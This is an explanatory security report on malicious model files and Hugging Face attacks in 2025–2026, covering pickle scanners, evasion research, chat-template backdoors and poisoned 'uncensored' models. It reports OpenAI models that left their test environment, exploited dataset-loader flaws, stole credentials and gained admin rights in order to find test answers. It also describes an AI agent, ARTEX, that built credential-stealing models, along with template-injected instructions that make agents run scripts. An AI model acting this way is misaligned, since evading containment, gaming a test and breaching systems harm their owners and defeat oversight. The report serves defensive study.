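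Many legitimate models need functions that weights_only blocks. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and 219 (15.4%) contained at least one such model. People downloaded those 219 repositories 79.6 million times in a month. To load one of these models, a user has to add the function to the allowed list by hand or switch the protection off. Some libraries, such as flair, switch it off for all their users.

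The researchers built PickleBall to make refusals rarer by giving each library its own list. PickleBall reads a library's source code and works out which types of object the library's models can contain, which types those objects can contain in turn, and which functions Python needs to rebuild them all. The analysis takes a median of 14 seconds and has to be repeated only when the library changes. When a user loads a model, PickleBall replaces Python's pickle module and enforces the list. If the file refers to a function that isn't on the list, PickleBall substitutes an empty stand-in and raises an error only if something tries to use it. A model can therefore still load if the missing function only restores, say, a record of its training settings.

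PickleBall refused 51 (20.2%) of the 252 benign files, which came from 16 libraries, and weights_only refused 95 (37.7%). Both blocked all 84 malicious files. The 95 files that weights_only refused were all the models from four libraries: flair, PyAnnote (for audio) and two versions of YOLO. PickleBall loaded 46 of those 95 but refused two speech models that weights_only accepted. Most of the files PickleBall refused, 44 of the 51, were YOLO models, which often refer to the same piece of code by different names.

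An attacker might still combine permitted functions into something harmful. Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack on either loader, but they did not rule one out.

A restricted loader can also have bugs. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, describes one that let a file run commands in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier even with weights_only switched on. The person who found it noted in the advisory, reproduced in OSV's *PyTorch*, that users switched the option on because PyTorch's documentation called it safe. Version 2.6.0, which made weights_only the default, also fixed the bug. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity but shows that it was not in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws, so it counts as a disclosure.

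### Two broken files

On 6 February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs (2025) announced that it had found two malicious models on Hugging Face that had evaded the hub's scanner. It named the technique nullifAI. Both models contained a reverse shell that connected to a fixed internet address, according to the *nullifAI* entry in the Cloud Native Computing Foundation's catalogue of supply-chain attacks.

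The uploader packed the models in 7z archives instead of the ZIP archives that PyTorch uses. That is probably why PickleScan did not flag them, according to Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub*. The pickles inside were also damaged at a point after the payload. PickleScan checked that a pickle was valid before searching it for dangerous functions, so the damage produced an error instead of a warning. Python's loader makes no such check, so it ran the payload before reaching the damage.

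ReversingLabs told Hugging Face about the models on 20 January. Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours, and PickleScan's handling of broken files improved. Karlo Zanki, who analysed the models for ReversingLabs, thought they looked more like a test of a new method than an active attack, according to CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable ‘pickles’*. The archive format supports his view, because PyTorch's normal loading function can't open a 7z file. Anyone who tried to load one of the models that way would have got an error and not been infected. A test doesn't require a reverse shell to a real address, but nullifAI is best classed as a disclosure because it has no known victim and its purpose is unclear.

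Two files are too few to measure how often a scanner fails. They exposed a bug that developers could fix, but fixing it left gaps in PickleScan's denylist. ReversingLabs noted that another company, Checkmarx, had already found functions that could run code and were missing from the list.

### Looking for every gap

Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Hide and Seek*, searched for such gaps systematically. They tested four scanners: the free versions of PickleScan and ModelScan, the version of PickleScan on Hugging Face, and Protect AI's online scanner.

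The researchers began with the places where a pickle can sit inside a model file. Libraries accept many kinds of archive and compressed file, including nested archives, partly so that old models still load. The researchers found 22 routes by which five popular libraries could reach a pickle. At the end of each, they put the most recognisable payload they could, a direct call to os.system. All four scanners missed the payload on 19 of the 22 routes. The best scanner, Protect AI's, covered only three routes, and not all of those completely.

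The researchers also looked for errors that would make a scanner stop before it finished, as the broken nullifAI files had done. They found nine, and seven of these got a malicious file past all four scanners.

The last gap was in the denylists. Python and its common libraries contain many functions with harmless-sounding names that pass their input to a dangerous function. Liu and colleagues wrote a program that traced data through the source code to find candidates. They then had a language model write an attack for each one and tested whether it worked. This produced 104 usable functions, and they found another 29 by hand. Some ran commands, while others could only read or write files. Protect AI's scanner missed 89% of the 133, and the other three missed nearly all of them.

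PickleScan on Hugging Face lists unfamiliar functions for the user to judge. Liu and colleagues doubt that this helps much, because harmless models also import unfamiliar functions, and users who see many warnings about them may stop reading. Even a careful user may not recognise that a function is dangerous if its name suggests that it formats an error message.

Protect AI paid the researchers $6,000 in bounties and updated its online scanner to cover some of the findings, with more than 40 reports still under review. Keras closed one route in version 3.9.0. The developers of TorchServe, a program for running PyTorch models on a server, considered another an intended feature. NVIDIA fixed one of two routes in NeMo, its toolkit for building AI models, and postponed fixing the other for a year, saying it was "unable to remediate it without rendering the application unusable". NeMo also turns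 off weights_only so that its existing models keep working.

### Replacing a trusted function

The 2025 attacks worked mainly because scanners did not recognise a file or a function. In *ShadowPickle*, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) also attacked the allowlist. They took 1,000 benign language models and made three malicious versions of each. The "package" version calls a function from a little-known PyPI package that can run commands. The "companion file" version calls a function in a Python file that comes with the model. The "overwritten module" version calls a function that scanners trust. It relies on the victim having already installed a package that replaces this function with the attacker's own.

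The researchers ran five tools on these 3,000 files and on 3,000 popular benign models. They also ran the tools on two older collections: 85 malicious files from the 2024 MalHug search and 57 attacks built with functions that Liu and colleagues had found. The table shows how many files each tool flagged or refused to load.

| Tool | MalHug files (85) | Attacks from Liu and colleagues (57) | Package (1,000) | Companion file (1,000) | Overwritten module (1,000) | Benign models (3,000) |
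|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | 84 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ModelScan | 84 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fickling | 85 | 57 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,834 |
| weights_only | 85 | 57 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 39 | 54 |
| ModelTracer | 63 | 45 | 907 | 953 | 821 | 0 |

PickleScan and ModelScan caught almost all the malicious files that strangers had uploaded to Hugging Face by mid-2024, but almost none of those that researchers later designed to evade them. The older files mostly use exec, which is on every denylist, and scanner developers have had two years to study them. The result is reassuring about people who copy an old payload, but it is little guide to how the scanners would perform against an attacker who has read the newer papers. The low score on Liu and colleagues' attacks also suggests that the free scanners had improved little against evasive files by 2026.

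Fickling flagged every malicious model, but it also flagged 94% of the benign ones, so its perfect score doesn't show that it can tell them apart.

Pradhan and colleagues also uploaded five examples to Hugging Face. JFrog's and Protect AI's scanners, ClamAV and VirusTotal flagged none of them. The hub's PickleScan marked the package and companion-file versions as suspicious because the functions were unfamiliar, but passed the overwritten module.

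The overwritten module is the most striking result because it got past weights_only 961 times in 1,000. It also requires the most from the victim, who has to install the attacker's package first. By then the attacker hardly needs the model, since a malicious package can run its own code, as the attacks on LiteLLM showed. The other two versions require the victim to switch weights_only off. Publishers can request both steps in a model card, and some honest ones do. Among the 3,000 most-liked text-generation repositories, the researchers found 31 with a requirements.txt file, which lists packages for the user to install.

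Pradhan and colleagues wrote fixes for Fickling and weights_only that check Python's modules for tampering before the model loads. They also advised hubs to scan the lists of packages that repositories ask users to install.

### Judging how a function is used

DITTO, which Qin and colleagues published in October 2026, tries to solve the problem that getattr poses for lists. When it finds an unfamiliar function, it checks how the pickle uses the function and bases its verdict on that.

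DITTO finds the pickle by using the loading code of the library that would normally open the model. It therefore handles archives and compression the same way as the real loader, which avoids the mismatches that Liu and colleagues exploited. The user can name the loading function, or DITTO can guess it from the file's extension. Just before Python would execute the pickle, DITTO diverts it to a simulated pickle machine.

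The simulated machine carries out harmless opcodes as usual. When the pickle tries to import, call or alter something outside PyTorch's allowlist, DITTO skips the operation, puts a placeholder on the stack, and records the operation and its inputs. If a later opcode uses the placeholder, DITTO records that too. The resulting trace shows where each risky object came from and what happened to it.

The full trace averages 2,995 steps, which is usually too long to be useful. DITTO works backwards from each risky operation and keeps only the steps that contributed to it, which leaves 404 on average. It then gives these steps to a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with the instruction that a benign model should call functions only to load its structure and weights. The language model explains how the pickle uses each risky function and labels the file "likely benign" or "likely malicious".

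DITTO cut the trace of one malicious file on Hugging Face from 258 steps to two. In those two steps, the pickle imported eval, a function that runs text as Python code, and called it on text the attacker had written. DITTO labelled the file malicious. For a YOLO11 model, the steps used getattr to fetch an ordinary method of the model and did not touch files, the network or other programs, so DITTO labelled it benign. ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling had all flagged the YOLO11 model.

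While developing DITTO, the researchers discovered another evasion. A pickle can refer to a function by a number, which Python looks up in a registry. An attacker can change the registry earlier in the same pickle, so that the dangerous function is not imported by name in the usual way. ModelScan passed both of the researchers' test files, and Fickling crashed on them. PickleScan flagged both, but only because they imported an unfamiliar module. DITTO identified the attack by tracking the change to the registry. The researchers reported the flaw to the affected developers before publishing.

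### The benchmark

Qin and colleagues tested the four scanners on 1,051 files, 959 benign and 92 malicious. They named the collection PickleBench, a name Pradhan and colleagues also use for a different test set.

| Scanner | Files it could scan | Malicious files missed | Benign files flagged | Average time per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 8.4% | 4.9% | 0.16 seconds |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 0% | 28.7% | 0.21 seconds |
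| Fickling | 98.9% | 1.2% | 99.5% | 0.25 seconds |
| DITTO | 100% | 0% | 0.7% | 4.21 seconds |

Each scanner's error rate covers only the files it could scan. PickleScan's 0% therefore leaves out seven malicious files with unusual packaging, which DITTO could open and the three older scanners could not. DITTO's figures are averages over three runs, because a language model may answer differently each time. DITTO flagged about seven benign files per run.

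In a preliminary test on a smaller collection, PickleScan flagged 177 of the 697 benign files it could scan, or 25.4%. This seems to contradict Pradhan and colleagues, who found that it flagged none of 3,000, probably because the two teams treated unfamiliar functions differently. Counting only functions on the denylist as alarms produces few false alarms but misses the package and companion-file attacks. Counting unfamiliar functions as well catches many more attacks but flags a quarter of benign files. Pradhan and colleagues had also checked that Hugging Face's own scanners had not flagged their benign models as unsafe, which made false alarms from PickleScan less likely.

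Qin and colleagues' survey of popular recent repositories included 8,859 pickle files with a Hugging Face scan result, of which 5,840 were labelled "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The team inspected the 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found all of them benign. Most were fine-tuned YOLO models that used getattr. ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling each flagged all 21.

This agrees with JFrog's claim in 2025 that more than 96% of the hub's "unsafe" labels on pickle files were wrong, though JFrog and the DITTO team both recommended their own scanners. The finding applies to repositories with more than 1,000 downloads a month. A malicious upload from a new account rarely becomes that popular before someone removes it, so an "unsafe" label on an obscure model deserves more attention than one on a well-known model.

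### How far to trust the result

DITTO's results are far better than those of the other scanners, but its authors built the test. They made nine of the 92 malicious files themselves to demonstrate weaknesses that DITTO was designed to overcome. The other 83 came from Kellas and colleagues, who had taken nearly all of theirs from the searches of 2024. The benchmark therefore contains few attacks that DITTO's designers had not seen. DITTO missed none of the 92 files, but even if future attacks resemble the old ones, that result is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true miss rate of about 3%.

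Qin and colleagues also inspected one of the 84 files that Kellas and colleagues had counted as malicious, ran it in a sandbox and found it benign. They moved it to the benign group.

The choice of language model also affects the verdicts. With GPT-4.1-nano in place of DeepSeek, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files. These were obvious proofs of concept, such as files that used a command to print a message, and GPT-4.1-nano classified them as harmless. Security companies have the same disagreement about the calculator. With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, DITTO made no mistakes.

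The researchers read all 20 false-alarm reports from the three runs. In seven, the language model's explanation described normal loading, but its verdict was "likely malicious". In the other 13, the trace didn't contain enough information to show that the file was harmless.

An attacker who knows that a language model will read the trace can include text meant to mislead the model. The researchers tested this by placing a comment before a malicious command, saying that what followed was routine and that warnings should be ignored. DITTO still flagged the file. The researchers acknowledge that a more sophisticated attempt might succeed, and the history of earlier scanners suggests that attackers will try.

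DITTO is also slow. At 4.2 seconds per file, it would take about seven weeks to scan a million files on the researchers' computer, compared with two or three days for PickleScan. The language model accounts for almost all of DITTO's time, so a hub could reduce it by running many copies of the model at once.

### When almost every file is harmless

A false-alarm rate of 0.7% sounds low, but on a hub it applies to an enormous number of harmless files. The share of alarms that are real is

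s × p / (s × p + f × (1 − p)),

where p is the proportion of files that are malicious, s is the proportion of malicious files that the scanner catches, and f is the proportion of benign files that it flags.

Suppose that 100 files in a million are malicious, and that each scanner can open every file and performs as it did in Qin and colleagues' tests. Nobody knows the true rate, but Zhao and colleagues found about one malicious model in 7,800 in 2024, or 128 in a million, including proofs of concept.

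| Scanner | False-alarm rate | False alarms | Malicious files caught | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DITTO | 0.7% | about 7,000 | 100 | 1.4% |
| ModelScan | 4.9% | about 49,000 | 92 | 0.19% |
| PickleScan | 28.7% | about 287,000 | 100 | 0.03% |

Even with DITTO, about 70 of every 71 alarms would be false. If a person needed ten minutes to check each one, DITTO's alarms would take about 1,200 hours, or 30 working weeks, and PickleScan's more than 20 years. If only ten files in a million were malicious, 0.14% of DITTO's alarms would be real.

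For half the alarms to be real, the scanner would have to flag only about one benign file in 10,000. A benchmark with 959 benign files is too small to show whether a scanner is that accurate. Even if the scanner flagged none of them, its true false-alarm rate could still be 0.3%, or about 30 files in 10,000. Researchers would need to check tens of thousands of benign files to measure a rate as low as one in 10,000.

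An alarm is still useful to someone deciding whether to load a model. Under the same assumptions, a flag from DITTO raises the chance that the file is malicious from one in 10,000 to one in 71, and a flag from PickleScan raises it to about one in 2,900. A user who can easily find another model should do so after a DITTO flag, and might reasonably ask for more evidence after a PickleScan flag. A hub that deleted every flagged file would remove thousands of harmless models to get rid of 100 malicious ones, which is a good reason for Hugging Face to label files and let the user decide.

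A restricted loader makes the base rate less important, because users have to investigate a file only if the loader refuses it and they need the model. They can then look for a safetensors version, ask the publisher which functions the model requires, or use a scanner such as DITTO to see what the pickle would do with those functions. None of this protects users whose library has already turned the restriction off.

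## Malicious models aimed at real users in 2026

The 2024 searches found plenty of hidden code on Hugging Face, but researchers probably wrote much of it. Several uploads in 2026 were more clearly malicious, because their code collected browser passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. Criminals used the hub in two different ways, although news reports describe all of these cases as malware on Hugging Face. Some only stored or advertised their malware there, while others published a model, or something that looked like one, for people to download and run.

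### The hub as a file store

Criminals like to host malware on well-known sites because security software learns to block servers with a bad reputation. *Hugging Face Repositories Used to Spread Android RAT* (Stahie, 2026) describes a campaign that the security company Bitdefender found in January. The attackers kept their malicious files on Hugging Face and targeted Android users, who didn't need to have heard of the site.

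A campaign in April used Hugging Face both to deliver malware and to store stolen files. It began with js-logger-pack, a package on npm, the main registry for JavaScript, that posed as a logging tool. Satou (2026) explains in *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* that installing the package ran a script that fetched a program from a Hugging Face repository, with versions for Windows, macOS and Linux. The program recorded keystrokes and the clipboard, and it checked the same repository for updates. On the operator's command, it could also pack up any folder and upload it to a private Hugging Face dataset. These downloads and uploads would not look unusual at a company whose developers use the hub every day.

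The account behind the repository had published six sports and computer-vision models in February, and added the malware on 19 April, four days before the report by Satou, a researcher at JFrog. Some of the commits carried the name of a real engineering executive, whom Satou believes the attacker was impersonating. Git lets users enter any author name, so the name on a commit is poor evidence of who made it. Satou tells anyone who installed the package to assume that their machine is compromised, but does not give the number of downloads or victims.

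At the end of November, criminals used the hub for advertising. According to TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages*, JFrog found 3,501 Spaces offering tools for the online game platform Roblox. The Spaces led visitors through GitHub to a fake download page with instructions to paste a command into Windows. The command installed a program that stole passwords. The attackers also created 201 model repositories, some of them empty. Hugging Face disabled the Spaces after JFrog reported them.

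None of these cases required anyone to load a model. The js-logger-pack campaign was a supply-chain attack, but it targeted npm users. A count of malicious Hugging Face pages that included the 3,501 Spaces would be very large and almost useless for judging the risk of downloading a model.

### Models as the lure

The following campaigns used a model, or a repository that pretended to hold one, to reach the people who download models.

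| Lure | What the user had to do | Payload | Time online | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake Qwen2 model, March | Load the model | Remote control of the computer | At least three days | No figure |
| Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter, May | Run a script from the repository | Theft of passwords, wallets and files | About a day | 244,000, probably inflated |
| Fake Llama and Mistral models, 24 November | Load the model with remote code allowed | Theft of server passwords and access tokens | Less than a day | No figure |
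| Two "uncensored" models from Mir2k, November | Paste a command that the model printed | Remote control, password theft, mining | One to two weeks | 1,946 by 27 November |
| Three "uncensored" models from timdedid, November | Ask a question while an agent could run commands | Unknown script | Until 29 November | 482 by 27 November |

None of them has a confirmed victim in the public accounts.

The March case resembled those of 2024. Someone uploaded a model on the 27th under the name of Alibaba's Qwen2. It contained a reverse shell that connected to a rented Amazon server in Singapore, according to *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face*. A researcher found the model on the 30th and reported it to Hugging Face and Amazon, and the model then disappeared from the hub. The borrowed name and the working connection suggest an attack, although bug hunters had used both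 before.

An upload found in May was even harder to classify. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes a repository called test-lora-weights, whose pickle files ran shell commands when someone loaded them. The commands examined the computer, read sensitive files and environment variables, and connected to outside servers. The word "test" in the name suggests an experiment, but an experiment had no need to read other people's files. Because its purpose is unclear, the upload belongs among the disclosures. Hugging Face had already flagged the repository as unsafe when Ali reported it on 5 May, but anyone could still download it.

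### 244,000 downloads in 18 hours

In late April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. By 7 May, a copy of its page under the account name Open-OSS topped Hugging Face's list of trending repositories. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) identified the copy as malicious that day, and Hugging Face removed it.

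The page told visitors to download the repository and run start.bat on Windows or loader.py on other systems. Many genuine models need setup, so this would not have seemed strange. According to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026), loader.py fetched its next command from a public text-sharing site. The attackers could therefore change the attack without editing the repository, and a scanner that examined only the repository would not have found the final program.

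That program ran only on Windows. The earlier stages requested administrator rights and set Microsoft's antivirus program to ignore the malware. The final stage took screenshots and collected cryptocurrency wallets, Discord login tokens and browser data, including session cookies, which can let someone into an account without the password or the second login step. It did not install itself permanently, but a single run is enough to steal this data.

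Neither safetensors nor PyTorch's restricted loader would have helped, because the fake model was only a pretext to get the user to start the malware directly by running a stranger's script.

The repository had about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in less than 18 hours. HiddenLayer thought these figures "were almost certainly artificially inflated", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI*. The average of almost four downloads a second, with one like for every 366 downloads, supports this. Хакер's *Фальшивый репозиторий OpenAI в Hugging Face занял первое место в рейтинге* (2026) adds that HiddenLayer attributed many of the likes to automatically created accounts.

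Download counts are probably easy to inflate. Hugging Face counts requests, so one script sending four a second could have produced the whole total, unless the hub filtered them out. The attackers had good reason to inflate the count, because a high number looks like a recommendation from thousands of other users, and a place on the trending list brings in people who were not searching for the model. Some of the downloads were therefore probably genuine, but nobody outside Hugging Face can tell how many.

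Fadilpašić nevertheless wrote in *A fake OpenAI repository has taken top spot on Hugging Face* that the criminals had distributed their malware to "more than 240,000 computers", but the malware worked only on Windows, and only after the user ran the script.

The case is still clearly a live campaign. HiddenLayer found a similar loader in six more repositories from another account, most named after Qwen or DeepSeek models. It also found links to an earlier npm campaign that spread known malware.

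### Thirteen repositories from an AI agent

On 24 November, a new account published llama-3.2-1b-tuned, supposedly a fine-tuned version of a small Meta model. JFrog investigated it the same day. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises the findings.

The repository contained three ways to run malicious code on a user's machine. Its configuration pointed to malicious Python files, which would run as remote code if the user allowed it. Two pickle files also carried the payload, and the chat template contained code meant to escape the template engine and run commands. On an up-to-date machine with the usual settings, only the Python files could have worked, because PyTorch 2.6 and later versions block the pickles by default and Transformers runs templates in a restricted engine. Some servers that run models use the template language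 without this restriction, so the chat template might have worked on those.

The payload collected environment variables, Kubernetes access tokens, and details of the machine's hardware and network. It then saved them as a new file in the attacker's Hugging Face repository. Blocking traffic to unknown servers would not have stopped this, because a machine that loads models has to reach Hugging Face. ThreatRoundup suggests letting such machines download from Hugging Face but not write to it.

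The payload first ran fourteen seconds after the upload, on the machine that had created it. It posted that machine's secrets to the hub, including an OpenAI key, a database password and a list of tasks. From this material, JFrog concluded with high confidence that ARTEX, an AI agent designed to attack computer systems, had built, uploaded and tested the model. In this case, ARTEX was running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. It was also operating a phishing server. JFrog has not identified the person directing ARTEX.

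The account next published nine malformed repositories to probe how software loads tokenizers. Five hours after the first model, it published mistral-7b-utterance, which contained no weights, so pickle scanners had nothing to detect. The hub showed no warning. This version looked for certain folders and database settings, which suggested that it targeted one particular model-serving system. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories that day. The two locations set up to receive stolen data were empty, so there were no known victims other than the agent's own machine.

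This was more likely a live campaign than a test, because the payload would have stolen real credentials from any stranger who loaded the model, and because of the phishing server. Some details do suggest a test. One of the Python files was called modeling_evil.py, a name a careful criminal would avoid, and someone testing a company's defences with its permission might also target a single system.

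### How a chat template can change an answer

The other models found in November used chat-template poisoning, in which an attacker rewrites a model's chat template. A normal template goes through the messages in order, labels each with its author and marks where the answer should begin. Because templates are written in Jinja2, which supports conditions, a template can also check whether the latest message contains a certain word and, if so, insert an instruction that the user never sees.

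We can describe the mechanism in the same way as a backdoor in the weights. Let x be the conversation, f(x) the text that a clean template makes from it, and p(y|f(x)) the probability of each possible answer y. For most conversations, a poisoned template g produces the same text, so g(x) = f(x). If x contains the trigger T, g(x) is f(x) with the attacker's instruction I added. The model then draws its answer from p(y|g(x)). The function p depends on the weights and is the same for both templates.

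This attack requires no training data, no graphics processors and hardly any skill. However, its trigger and instruction are written in plain text, so anyone who opens the right file can see them, unlike a backdoor in the model's weights, which nobody can find by reading the numbers. The attack also works only if the model obeys the extra instruction.

Fogel demonstrated the method for the company Pillar Security in *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* (July 2025). Patrick Peng had earlier used malicious templates to run code on the computer that loaded the model, whereas Fogel's template changed the model's answers. He altered the template of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, so that the model inserted a malicious script whenever a user asked for a web page. It handled requests for jokes or general information as usual. A developer who tried a few such requests would have noticed nothing,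 and might then have put a generated page online, where the script would reach other people.

Fogel also found a way to hide the text from anyone who looked for it. A GGUF repository often holds several versions of one model, compressed to different sizes, and each file has its own template. Hugging Face's page displayed only the first file's template, so an attacker could put a clean template in that file and a poisoned one in the version that most people download. Fogel reported this in June 2025. Hugging Face replied a week later that this was a display issue, not a vulnerability, but that it would keep the problem in mind. The makers of LM Studio replied that users were responsible for choosing trustworthy models.

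Hugging Face's reply had some merit, since every program was working as designed. But it left careful users at risk, because the page they would naturally check could show a different template from the one they were about to run.

In February 2026, *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, by Fogel and colleagues, tested the method on 18 models from seven families and on four of the programs that run them. With the trigger present, the models' accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15% on average. In another test, the models gave out web addresses chosen by the attacker more than 80% of the time. Without the trigger, performance did not measurably change.

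The researchers also tested agents in 3,868 trial runs on two benchmarks. The poisoned templates made the agents misuse their tools and got past every defence the benchmarks included against injected instructions. Such defences generally deal with hostile text in a web page or document that an agent reads. A template can instead add its instruction to the system prompt, where the operator tells the model how to behave throughout the conversation. *BadTemplate* (2026), another study from the same month, also placed its hidden instruction there.

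Nobody had yet shown that criminals were using the method. For *Trust at Inference Time*, Hodgkinson searched for malicious templates in January 2026, when Hugging Face listed 156,838 GGUF models. His program fetched only about the first 20 MB of each file, which was enough to read the template, and discarded duplicates. He inspected the roughly 50 templates that remained. They differed in style or to suit different software, and he found no malicious ones. He called the attack "plausible but currently unexploited".

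### A program in the file and a command in the answer

By late November that description was out of date. On the 26th, Düzgün scanned the public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five poisoned GGUF models from two accounts, Mir2k and timdedid. All five were advertised as uncensored, meaning altered so that they no longer refuse requests. People who want such models usually can't get them from the original company, so they are used to downloading them from strangers.

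Mir2k's two models carried a Windows program called ollie, attached after the weights, where it did not affect the models and could not start by itself. One file had half a megabyte of filler after the program, which hid it from scanners that check only the last few kilobytes. In the other file, the program was compressed, which removed the patterns that antivirus programs recognise. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) reports that neither antivirus programs nor pickle scanners flagged the live files.

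On 26 November the account replaced both chat templates. The new ones told the model to begin every answer with a line of PowerShell code. If the user ran this line in PowerShell, it found the model file on the disk, extracted the hidden program and started it. Because the victim had already downloaded the malware with the model, the code didn't need to fetch it from a suspicious address. The program could steal saved passwords, record keystrokes, target cryptocurrency wallets and take pictures with the webcam. It also mined the cryptocurrency Monero when the computer was idle.

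Each half of the attack looked less dangerous alone. A check of the templates would have found nothing wrong before the 26th, and afterwards would have found a strange command but not the program it was meant to start. The delay also limited the attack, because a downloaded model does not change when its publisher edits the repository. Anyone who had downloaded Mir2k's models earlier had the hidden program but not the instruction that would lead them to run it. Perhaps the attacker wanted the models to collect some downloads before they began to behave oddly, or had not finished the attack.

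Secondary reports disagree about how long the delay was. ThreatRoundup says that Mir2k created 14 repositories on 22 November, 12 of them empty and named after models people were expecting. HeadTopics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告* dates the two uploads to 14 and 16 November. Düzgün's summary gives only the date of the change, 26 November, and says it came "days later". 黃's Hong Kong news report, *免費本地AI藏致命木馬｜Hugging Face現5款毒模型 教你3招自保*, says the early files were completely clean, which contradicts Düzgün's account that a program was planted first and activated later.

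The models from timdedid had no hidden program and were meant for agents. When a user's message contained the words "What is", the template added a false system instruction telling the agent to download and run a script. The user did not have to copy and paste anything, but the agent had to have permission to run commands and had to follow the instruction. The three models were identical copies of a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, which is small for agent work, so few people may have used them in agents. Nobody recovered the script, and its purpose remains unknown.

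Hugging Face removed all five models on 29 November, according to 黃. By then their download count had risen from 2,428 to 2,807. Some of the extra 379 downloads may have come from researchers who had read Düzgün's article and wanted a sample.

### What the Malspark scan could find

Most of the repositories that Düzgün scanned for his Malspark blog had no chat template. According to ThreatRoundup, the scan examined 572,184 templates. The scanner, gguf-radar, reads a template without running the model and looks for suspicious instructions. In GGUF files it also looks for data in places where the model has no use for it, such as after the weights. This second check could have found Mir2k's files even before the templates changed, whereas a search like Hodgkinson's could not have, because it read only the beginning of each file.

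Five malicious repositories in 3.27 million is about one in 655,000. In 2024, Zhao and colleagues reported about one malicious model in 7,800. The searches differed too much for this 80-fold difference to measure a change in Hugging Face's safety. Zhao and colleagues looked for code in pickle and Keras files, and their search included proofs of concept and covered files uploaded over more than two years. Düzgün looked for two particular methods in the files that were online on one day.

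His scan would therefore have missed many of the year's other attacks. Hugging Face had deleted the fake Privacy Filter months before, and the malicious script in that repository was in neither a template nor a GGUF file. The ARTEX repositories had been gone for two days. A scan of public model repositories also leaves out private ones, datasets and Spaces.

Subtler malicious templates are another likely gap. An instruction to run PowerShell is a good sign of an attack because a legitimate template has no need for one. An instruction to recommend a certain library when the user asks for login code could look like the publisher's preference, even if the library belongs to the attacker. A scanner can list unusual templates, but a person has to judge the purpose of each instruction.

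The scan also could not detect harmful behaviour in the weights. *Mind the Gap* shows that attackers can use GGUF quantisation to hide such behaviour. Before people run a model on a desktop computer, they usually quantise it, which means rounding its weights so that they take up less space. The researchers trained models that behaved well at full precision and badly after rounding. On a test of how often a model wrote insecure code, the two versions differed by 88.7 percentage points. A file with this kind of backdoor has an ordinary template and nothing after the weights. Gguf-radar can rebuild a suspicious file without its hidden data, but it leaves the weights unchanged, so the backdoor would survive.

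Düzgün's article does not show that any of the downloads led to an infection, although its headline refers to "victims". He may count anyone who received a dangerous file as a victim, but most readers will take the word to mean someone whose computer the malware took over. Mir2k's models account for 1,946 of the 2,428 downloads. To be infected through one of them, a person had to use Windows, have a version with the new template, get the command from the model and then run it. The new template had been online for about a day when Düzgün counted the downloads, so many of them probably predate it.

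Users could settle part of the question by checking their own computers. Düzgün and ThreatRoundup both published signs to look for, including the folder that ollie creates when it runs. The folder would be evidence that the program had started, whereas a model file with the program still attached shows only that somebody downloaded it. If the folder turned up on the computer of someone who was not studying the malware, Mir2k's campaign would count as a live incident.

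## The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face through a dataset

The July 2026 breach has a confirmed victim, Hugging Face itself, unlike the 2026 campaigns that used a model as a lure. Hugging Face's servers processed a malicious dataset, which ran code on them without any user having to download it. The intruders were OpenAI models that had left the environment where their hacking skills were being tested and were looking for the test's answers on Hugging Face. The breach counts as a confirmed live incident because Hugging Face found the intruders in its systems and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that they were its models.

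### From reading files to running code

Hugging Face processes uploaded datasets, partly so that visitors can search them. A dataset's configuration specifies where its data are and how to read them. A program called a loader follows these instructions on a worker, one of the company's production machines. The agents (the models and the software that let them act) exploited two flaws in this loader.

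The first was a file disclosure flaw. HDF5, a format for large collections of numbers, lets a file keep some of its data in other files. The agents' dataset named files on the worker's disk, and the loader returned their contents as if they belonged to the dataset. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the loader checked web addresses against a list of permitted ones but did not check local paths. The agents obtained the worker's source code and its environment variables, which contained passwords and access tokens, before any hostile code had run.

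The other flaw allowed template injection. A template engine treats some of the text it receives as instructions, so anyone who supplies that text can give it instructions. The agents put a Jinja2 template in the dataset's configuration, and when the loader evaluated it, the worker ran their Python code. Chat templates are also written in Jinja2, but this template ran on the hub's machine instead of a user's.

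In July 2026 the agents needed only a configuration file, which most people would regard as data. HiddenLayer's 2024 demonstration against Hugging Face's conversion service had needed a pickle file, and the malicious datasets that Zhao and colleagues found that year contained Python scripts.

### How stolen credentials widened the access

After compromising one worker, the agents took control of the machine it ran on, collected credentials for the company's cloud services and clusters (groups of servers), and moved into several internal clusters. According to noze, they used a single stolen credential on the evening of 11 July to gain administrator rights over several clusters at once. The credential belonged to a shared service account that someone had mistakenly placed in the most powerful group of users. The agents also obtained a key for signing identity tokens, so they could issue valid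 tokens themselves.

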